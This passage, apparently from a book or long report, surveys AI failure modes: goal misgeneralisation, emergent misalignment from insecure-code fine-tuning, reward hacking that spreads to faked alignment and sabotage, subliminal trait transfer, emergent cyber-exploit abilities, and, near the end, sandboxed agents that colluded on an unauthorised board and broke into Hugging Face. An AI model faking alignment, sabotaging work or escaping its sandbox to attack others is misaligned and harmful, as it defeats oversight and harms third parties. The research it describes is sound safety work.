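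The researchers asked five clinicians which features should always raise or always lower the chance of survival. After further discussion with one clinician, they settled on nine, including age, tumour stage and the level of prostate-specific antigen in the blood. They then trained a second model whose predicted survival could never rise as any of these nine increased. This constraint removed the strange curves without reducing performance. Both models had an AUC of 0.77, which means that 77 percent of the time, each ranked a random survivor above a random patient who had died.

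D'Amour and colleagues had tested what happens when the training procedure stays the same and only chance varies. The cancer study adds evidence that deliberately changing a model's behaviour need not worsen its performance either, and it tracks the effect of more data. Vallon and colleagues trained pairs of constrained and unconstrained models on samples of between 100 and 8,000 patients, with 300 samples of each size. With 100 or 200 patients, the constrained models performed better. With more patients, the two performed equally well, and the gap between their predictions narrowed but levelled off above zero. Collecting more records of the same kind would probably not have removed the disagreement. However, constraints that contradicted the clinicians' knowledge worsened performance.

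It is less clear whether doctors can recognise the better model from individual cases. Six clinicians reviewed 216 patients. For each patient, a clinician saw two charts of the features that had most influenced the two models' predictions and picked the prediction they preferred. They were more likely to choose the constrained model when the charts differed more (p = 0.031). Only one clinician saw each patient, so the study cannot show whether two doctors would have agreed. The data also left out every patient who was alive at last contact but had less than ten years of follow-up, while keeping those who had died within ten years. This would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to use one of the models, though it matters little for comparing them.

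### The agent that ran past the coin

When given an unfamiliar input, a system that takes actions can fail in a more purposeful way than an image classifier, which gives a wrong label. In the simple video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on randomly generated CoinRun levels. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, so the reward matched what the designers wanted. In every training level, however, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the right-hand end, still jumping over obstacles competently.

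Let R be the reward for reaching the coin, and R′ an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. For every run τ on a training level,

$$R(\tau) = R'(\tau)$$

An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right collect the same points on these levels, so further training on them cannot favour seeking the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to produce whichever goal is easier to learn, and running right is easier to learn than recognising a coin and steering towards it.

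Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking, in which the score stays high, because the coin agent's score falls as soon as the coin moves. It also differs from an ordinary loss of skill, in which the agent would run into the first obstacle. This matters for safety because an agent that has kept its skills can do more damage than one that has lost them.

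It is hard to tell what goal an agent has because the same behaviour can fit several. The coin agent might have been heading for a tall wall or simply moving right, and further experiments favoured the second explanation. The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two accounts of an agent's path, one in which it pursues some goal and one in which it follows fixed habits. To count as goal misgeneralisation, the path must be more probable under the first account and the reward must be low. The researchers calculated these probabilities explicitly only in a small grid world.

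In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels when the coin could be anywhere. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin often lay on its path. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who looked only at the success rate could easily conclude that the agent had learned to pursue the coin but was not very good at getting it.

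The repair requires only a small change to the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of them, the agent went for it much more reliably. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about 55 percent of the time, it loses less than 1 percent of all available points because of those levels, but even that small loss was enough to make training favor seeking the coin. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was also enough to train an agent that found coins anywhere.

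A little variety in training is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a small area near the corner, the agent still headed for the corner, and the habit faded only when the area was quite large. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Its training had not determined whether the goal was defined by colour or by shape, and a designer would have had to think of that question in advance to add the right examples.

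### Insecure code and violent answers

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task raises the same question about how far a lesson extends. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on some 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning the flaw. The data contained no violence and no opinions about humanity. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes said that AI should rule over people or gave dangerous advice.

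As in the coin game, the training examples fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code when asked for code, and a broad one, to harm the user whenever possible. The controls support this reading. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. It also did not appear when the assistant in the training examples wrote the same insecure code for a user who had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Those examples no longer fitted a rule about harming the user.

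The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the often-quoted rate of 20 percent comes from eight questions that the original researchers selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. That is still far too high for a product, but the model gave acceptable answers to most questions.

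Fine-tuning may simply have damaged the model, leading a grader to mistake confused answers for malicious ones. To guard against this, the original evaluation counted only answers that a second grading found coherent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of eight open models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets, found that coherence did fall, but mostly as a general side effect of fine-tuning rather than a sign of misalignment. It also notes that a loss of ability can lower a model's scores without any change in its inclinations, and identifies models in which both happened. Comparing models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code is a further safeguard, because both kinds of training should do similar general damage.

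### Which models are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein attempted the largest replication with such a comparison. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, separately on secure and insecure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored each completion's alignment from 0 to 10. One opening was about being betrayed by someone the speaker trusted. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, but wrote about hunting the person down with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

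GPT-4o showed the effect clearly. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so with both random seeds tested. Three more had a significant result with only one seed. For example, Llama-3.1-70B's average mark fell by 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the second drop was significant. Chance in training therefore seems to influence how broadly a model misbehaves, as it influenced D'Amour's image classifiers. Two seeds are too few to measure how large this influence is.

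The researchers found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect, and they suggest a threshold at about 200 billion parameters. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because only four of their models were that large, including GPT-4o, whose size came from an outside estimate, and one of the four was among the inconsistent cases. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relationship with size. It also raises the possibility that one model looked resistant only because the fine-tuning method had little effect on its unusual architecture.

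The choice of dataset may explain part of the conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42 percent of the time after training on bad medical advice, but never after training on insecure code. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly misaligned by their measure. However, misalignment from medical advice is less surprising than misalignment from insecure code, because the medical examples directly teach disregard for people's safety and the test includes questions about it.

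Their most practical finding is that the misalignment usually appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had learned most of the coding task. They saved each model every few steps and looked for the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. On average, that version had already learned 93 percent of the task. In five of the seven cases with a significant effect, it had learned at least 90 percent. Outsiders cannot access intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so the researchers instead cut the size of its training steps to 3 percent of the default. This kept 97.7 percent of the task performance and removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment.

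These figures come from searching for the best stopping point on the same benchmark that had detected the problem, and a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. Early stopping also failed for medical advice, where misalignment appeared long before the model had mastered the task. When Schreiber and Goldstein used hostile prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. For that model, stopping early seems to have made the misbehaviour less visible without removing it.

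### A persona, a direction or a distance

Several explanations of why one lesson affects so much other behavior refer to patterns in a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks these numbers down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found features for what they called a misaligned persona, and strengthening or weakening these features changed how much the model misbehaved. On this account, pretraining on human text has already taught the model to imitate bad characters, and fine-tuning on insecure code makes it more likely to imitate one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives a similar explanation.

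*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) hypothesises that training on insecure code erodes earlier safety training, which would let tendencies from the original model return. To test this, it compares the internal activity of one Qwen coding model before safety training, after it, and after training on insecure code. The two accounts are compatible, since weaker safety training could also allow a bad character to emerge.

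Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that both kinds of explanation pay too little attention to the data. They recorded the original model's activations for the fine-tuning examples and averaged them into a central point μ. For a new prompt with activations h, they measured the distance

$$d = 1 - \frac{h \cdot \mu}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert \mu \rVert}$$

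which is 0 when h and μ point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 grade how harmful its answers were. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the fine-tuning data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. In the models before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero. A developer could thus estimate where misbehaviour will be worst before fine-tuning begins.

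Part of that high figure comes from the method. Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the correlation from the network layer where it was strongest, though they found the pattern in many layers. Their grader's marks correlated only moderately, at 0.60, with a person's.

Their experiments with format are harder to explain away. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, kept the content but cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. An earlier study had found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets shared nearly the same "misalignment direction" in their activations. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets in similar formats, such as medical and financial advice, where the similarity was 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but between medical advice and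 insecure code it was −0.04. Removing the direction found in a model trained on bad medical advice lowered that model's rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent. Removing the direction found in an insecure-code model instead raised the medical model's rate to 15.3 percent.

The same paper argues that a fine-tuned model has not simply adopted an evil persona. If it had, it should behave like a model whose system prompt orders it to be evil, and such models showed no relation between distance and harm on average (−0.08). But the results differed widely between models, with +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo. The Olmo figure is almost identical to the one for the same model after fine-tuning. A persona might also come out more strongly when a prompt resembles the training data. The evidence counts against a single evil persona that is equally strong in every context, but it doesn't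 rule out personas that depend on context.

Another result may matter more to testers than the dispute over causes. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question, without changing its meaning, could move the average harm score of the answers by more than 50 points out of 100, so testing only one wording of a question may miss a problem entirely.

### Cheating that spreads

A company is unlikely to fine-tune an assistant on thousands of examples of deliberately insecure code, but faulty rewards can encourage reward hacking by accident, which makes it a more realistic route to the same result. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They took a pretrained model, gave it information about ways to cheat, and trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models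 and knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its developers' aims, and sabotage work when it ran as a coding agent.

Anthropic then gave the model standard safety training with chat-style prompts. It behaved well in later chat tests but remained misaligned in agent tasks. This is another case of underspecification, since a model that is safe only in chats would do as well in chat tests as one that is safe everywhere. More varied safety training worked better. The environments in this study were real, but the researchers used prompts or specially written documents to tell the model how to cheat, so the study shows that misalignment can arise this way but not how often it does. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work in which fine-tuning on reward hacks had little or no broad effect on two smaller Qwen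 models. Much of what spreads is also harmless, such as the creature words that appeared outside ChatGPT's Nerdy personality.

Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that it may cheat, also worked for Anthropic. When the model has permission, cheating no longer fits a rule about defying the user, much as writing insecure code for a security class did not. In an experiment that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, a similar method reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 percent to about 3 percent.

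Such repairs reduce misbehaviour but do not eliminate it, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* collects the evidence. Suitable prompts can still bring out the misbehaviour in inoculated models. In a separate test of inoculation, two of six models became more willing to comply with open requests for the behaviour that the training was meant to prevent. A study of three mitigations that developers use in practice found that all of them lowered the rate of misalignment, but particular triggers, including some innocent prompts, still produced it. A test that does not include those triggers will miss the remaining misalignment.

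### Traits that pass through numbers

In all these cases, someone who read the training data could at least have seen the flawed code or the cheating. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case in *Subliminal Learning* where reading the data would not have helped. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it produce sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that did not fit the required format, they fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student became fond of owls too. When the teacher was misaligned, the student also became misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations as well.

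The effect depends on the two models having the same starting point. Suppose that both begin with parameters θ₀, and that acquiring the trait moved the teacher by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. A student that takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's moves by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. Comparing this movement with the teacher's gives

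$$\Delta^{\top}(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and moves towards it whenever their outputs differ. The argument holds whatever the outputs are about.

The proof covers only small steps and the overall direction of change, so it does not guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. If the student had a different starting point, it would have a different J and the argument would fail. In the experiments, the trait generally did not transfer between unrelated models. However, developers who fine-tune a model on text from another version of the same model do meet the condition of a shared starting point. OpenAI could search its data for goblins and delete them, but a list of numbers would have given it nothing to search for. Developers who train on such data need to know which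 model produced it and whether that model was sound. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend preventing misalignment in the first model rather than trying to correct it in its successors.

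## Abilities that nobody trained for

Developers can misjudge what a model is able to do as well as how it will behave. In pretraining, a model can acquire any skill that helps to predict text, even one that nobody set as a goal. The training text contains sums, for example, and a model that can add will give "632" a higher probability after "347 + 285 =" than a model that has only memorised common answers. An emergent ability is one that appears in larger or further trained models without having been a training target. (Emergent misalignment, despite its name, is a change in how a model tends to behave.)

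Many of these abilities are welcome, but they cause trouble when developers have set their safeguards for a weaker system. Companies decide who may use a model, which requests to block, and what an agent may reach on a network based partly on what they believe the model can do. Suppose a coding assistant can find security holes but can't turn them into working attacks. Letting everyone use it to search for holes mostly helps defenders. If the next version can do both, the same permission also helps attackers.

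### Jumps with scale

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that developers could not predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They measured a model's scale mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

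One example from Wei and colleagues is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, although their training compute differed by several factors of ten. Accuracy then rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. Google's LaMDA improved similarly, but only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations. The threshold therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues noted that better training data might lower it.

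Experts can misread why a model fails. On a language test called Word in Context, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, beat chance without the major redesign they had proposed.

Some techniques also worked only at scale. Getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, but improved much larger ones. (Another group soon got the second technique to work in smaller models of a different design.)

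Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence might be misleading, because a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought the scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer has no steps that could earn partial credit.

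### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes scoring the main explanation. Suppose a task takes L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent. The chance of a perfect result is then

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

For a task with ten steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting one step right | Average number of correct steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
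|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next, but the last column shows almost nothing and then a rapid rise. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden. When p is 0.6, a model has a better than even chance of scoring zero on a 100-problem test.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer. By this measure, the same outputs improved steadily as the models got larger. When they kept the original strict score but used a larger test, even the smallest model performed above chance. They also reviewed claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92 percent of these claims relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores. One requires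 an exact match with the correct text, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. When they replaced the second with a score based on the probability itself, LaMDA's jumps in performance disappeared.

Researchers have even produced an apparent jump in ability on purpose. In a family of small networks that reconstruct images, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen limit, a new "ability" seemed to appear suddenly.

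The paper does not deny that genuine emergence can occur, and its authors could not query several of the models said to show jumps, including PaLM. The jump in the last column is also real in one sense. A person who needs all ten steps gets almost nothing from a model that averages six, and an attack on a computer network may achieve nothing if one stage fails. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the choice of score depends on what counts as mastering the task as well as on mathematics.

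Measuring partial progress may help developers anticipate when a model will succeed at the whole task. But on long tasks, small errors in the measurement cause large errors in the prediction. If developers estimate that a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, the formula predicts success on a 32-step task in 19 percent of attempts. If the true figure is 97 percent, the model will succeed in 38 percent. Steps in real tasks are also not independent, because an early mistake can make every later step harder.

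### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Some jumps persist when researchers change the score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluated models on two large multiple-choice tests at intermediate points in their training. It scored them by accuracy, by the probability of the correct answer, and by the same kind of probability-based score that had removed LaMDA's jumps. All three scores began to improve markedly only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The paper therefore proposes defining emergence by a model's loss instead of its size. The persistent jumps conflict with the LaMDA result, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so each may be right about its own case.

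*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes many jumps in ability to chance. Most studies train one model of each size, which hides how much the outcome depends on the random seed. The researchers trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly could not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. The two groups remained visible when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

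Suppose 30 percent of training runs produce an ability at one model size and 70 percent do at a larger size. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 49 percent chance of finding the ability only in the larger one, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. There is also a 9 percent chance of the reverse, in which the ability seems to disappear with scale.

The experiments also revealed a real threshold. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers. Even then, most runs failed until the models were considerably larger. If a dangerous ability behaved like this, its absence from one small model would be weak evidence that models of that size could not have it.

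Abrupt changes also occur within a single training run. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 language models by Olsson and colleagues. In every model with more than one layer, earlier text suddenly became much more useful for predicting later text after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The benefit, measured in units of loss, rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Because this measure is continuous, a strict pass mark cannot have produced the jump.

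The change coincided with the formation of induction heads, parts of the network that continue a pattern by copying. If "Richard Feynman" has already appeared in a text and "Richard" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Richard" and raises the probability of "Feynman". *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time during training. These findings show that learning can reorganise a network quickly while its overall loss falls smoothly. They concern one model over time, so they do not prove that abilities jump as models get larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

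### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Induction needs a simpler component to form first, a previous-token head, which passes on information about the token just before the current one. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used this component as an early warning. Howe trained 30 small models on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random seeds. They acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head typically reached a set strength 975 steps earlier, and the order in which the models reached that strength almost exactly predicted the order in which they acquired induction. Checking when the loss fell below a threshold predicted the order equally well, but even the best threshold typically gave only 50 steps of warning.

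Howe turned this into a rule that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. He published the rule before training new models to test it. It held for all ten models in a test with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and for nine of ten in a test with a different artificial language.

Howe's fixed-delay rule failed when he halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The gap between the alarm and the ability more than doubled. Looking back over 80 runs, he found that the alarm usually came after about 84 percent of the time the ability took to appear. He therefore made the delay proportional, predicting that induction would appear between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, all five models developed induction within that range. Five successes are weak evidence of high reliability, since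 a rule that works only 55 percent of the time would get five out of five in about one in 20 such tests.

To check for false alarms, Howe made models that could not learn induction, either by removing repetition from the training text or by giving them only one layer. None of the first 15 set off the alarm. He then trained ten more on a language he had designed so that looking at the previous token was useful even without induction, and all ten set it off. The false alarms disappeared when he also required an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour. In models that did learn induction, this combined signal still gave a typical warning of 1,900 steps.

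Howe lists several obstacles to using the method on leading models:

- Researchers know which component precedes induction, but not what precedes most of the abilities that worry them.
- A company usually trains one leading model at a time and has no blocked copies on which to measure false alarms.
- A change in the training recipe can invalidate the calibration.
- Nobody knows why the alarm comes at about 84 percent of the way, or whether that fraction holds for other abilities and designs.

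Howe worked alone, on a single consumer graphics card, and registered his predictions in his own public code repository instead of with a third party. His method also requires someone to name the ability in advance, so a company could use it to predict when a suspected ability was about to appear, but not to anticipate one that nobody had thought to look for.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's computer security abilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the company said it had trained the model for coding, reasoning and autonomous work, but not specifically for security tasks. This is plausible, because attacking a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as repairing it. But outsiders cannot inspect the training data, and the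 model may have had relevant practice even if security was not a training target.

Security researchers distinguish between finding a vulnerability, which is a potentially dangerous flaw, and writing an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to do something the owner has forbidden. The clearest advance was in writing exploits. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a commentary on Anthropic's reports, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 turned the flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits 1 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Mythos Preview. A safeguard that relied on the model failing to write exploits would have held for Opus 4.6 but been almost useless for Mythos Preview.

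Anthropic restricted access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme it said it started because of the capabilities it had observed (Anthropic, 2026). Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Cisco could use the model to secure important software. Classifiers flagged risky requests but, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber section of the model's system card, did not block any because the users were trusted defenders. For future models on general release, Anthropic planned to block forbidden uses and most requests with a high risk of misuse, including exploit development.

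The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the model with a trend it was already tracking. AISI estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, as CyberScoop explains. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. The first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether this was the start of a faster trend.

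AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to controlling all of it, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. A summary by the blog AppSec Adventures (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. Counting only finished attacks would have missed Opus 4.6's partial progress, because every earlier model would have scored zero.

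Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, in AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts. If the steps were equally hard and independent, the success rate on each step would only have to rise from 96.3 to 98.4 percent to double the overall rate from 30 to 60 percent. The newer version also finished a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

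These simulations had no active defenders. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* concludes from AISI's earlier evaluation that the model could not reliably attack well-protected networks on its own.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is a check by a separate research organisation, although it relies partly on results from AISI and the developers. It combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of them about exploits, and placed Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: three to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

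The evidence for a leap in the ability to find flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so more searching may explain part of the increase. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI infers that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in judging which ones are real and serious.

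### When a test understates an ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. A poor prompt or harness, missing tools or a small budget can make a model appear to lack an ability that it has. Developers who rely on such a test result may choose safeguards that are too weak, even if the model never changes after the test.

A model may fail a test simply because it does not answer in the required form. Zhao and colleagues made 80 versions of a small Qwen model by resetting some of its final parameters and training it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, one group of models scored near zero on a test where random guessing would give 25 percent. These models were not producing valid multiple-choice answers, so the score was a poor measure of their knowledge. Wei and colleagues found that prompts that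 leave no room for intermediate steps can also hide large models' ability to solve mathematics problems.

Missing tools or a poor harness can also hide an ability. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, a test in which models try to attack 41 known and since repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The highest grade requires an attack that can run any code the attacker chooses. With the standard harness, Mythos Preview earned this grade on 21 flaws and no other model earned it on any. In a private harness, however, one of the other models earned it on two.

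Limits on turns, time and tokens can keep a test from revealing everything a model can do. ExploitBench stops an attempt after 300 turns, and one version adds messages encouraging the model to continue if it gives up early. ExploitGym, a larger benchmark with 898 flaws, allows two hours per attempt. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15, but neither number measures what the models could do with a day per attempt. In AISI's simulated attacks, Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens, and AppSec Adventures notes that the model's results were still improving at that limit.

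The number of attempts matters as well. If a model succeeds with probability q on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

A model that succeeds in 5 percent of single attempts has a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports the results of its own simulated attacks as the chance of at least one success in repeated attempts. That figure is more relevant than the single-attempt rate if an attacker could keep trying without being caught.

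Even good elicitation cannot reveal an ability beyond what a test's hardest question requires. Cheng and colleagues write that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 had appeared to match Mythos Preview partly because both models scored near the maximum on the tests first used to compare them. Some comparisons had also used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

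Test conditions can also lead testers to overestimate an ability. ExploitGym's standard setting turns off common defences, so its results overstate what the same attacks would achieve against a fully protected system. However, turning off the defences helps testers notice an ability early, when a model can still use it only under easy conditions.

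## Failures between parts that each work

The tests in the previous section measure what one model can do, but in use a model works alongside other agents, shared software and people. Each part can meet its own requirements while the combination does harm, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander.

### Two safe agents and a forbidden outcome

Suppose a company runs two AI agents, one that can read confidential customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, and another that can email anyone but cannot open the records. A tester who examines them separately will find that neither can leak a record. But if the agents can pass text to each other, the first can send a record to the second, which can then email it outside the company.

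Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, states this as a theorem. It describes a system by its capabilities and by rules of the form "anyone who has all of these capabilities can also obtain that one". The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything that someone who starts with the set can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Let r be reading the records, s sending email outside, and f the forbidden leak. The only rule is that r and s together give f. Then

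$$\mathrm{cl}(\{r\}) = \{r\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{s\}) = \{s\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{r, s\}) = \{r, s, f\}$$

A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Here {r} and {s} are both safe, but their union is not, so combining only safe agents does not guarantee a safe system. This can happen because some rules require several capabilities at once. If every rule required only one, two agents together could reach only what at least one of them could already reach alone, and testing each agent separately would be enough.

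Spera admits that the mathematics is not new, and that security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions. Spera gives some evidence that the theorem's condition is common. Of 900 multi-step tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6 percent included a step that needed several capabilities together. That figure doesn't show how often such combinations are dangerous. Spera has a commercial interest, since a provisional patent covers the method.

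The model makes strong assumptions. Someone must have listed every capability, rule and forbidden outcome. An agent either has a capability or lacks it, never loses one it has, and can always use a rule once it meets that rule's conditions. Combining two agents means pooling all their capabilities, which assumes that they can communicate.

Checking one combination is quick if the list of rules is complete. Spera claims that it is much harder to decide whether a combination is a smallest unsafe one, meaning that it is unsafe but would be safe without any one of its members. This looks like a mistake, because the paper's own fast algorithm can decide this by computing the closure of the whole combination and then of the combination without each member in turn. Finding all the smallest unsafe combinations can take very long, since their number can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities.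 But the main practical difficulty is completing the list, because the method cannot detect a danger that depends on a rule nobody has thought of.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

An obvious response to the theorem is to keep agents apart, as OpenAI intended to do in July 2026. From 7 July it ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 software flaws. Each agent had its own sandbox, a computing environment without direct access to the internet or to the other agents. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

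Between 11 and 13 July, some of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on its production servers and copied four private code repositories. A technical report by OpenAI and METR's separate *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August, describe the attack in detail. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

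The agents could find one another because they all used an internal service for installing software packages. Nobody had designed this service to keep its users from communicating. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

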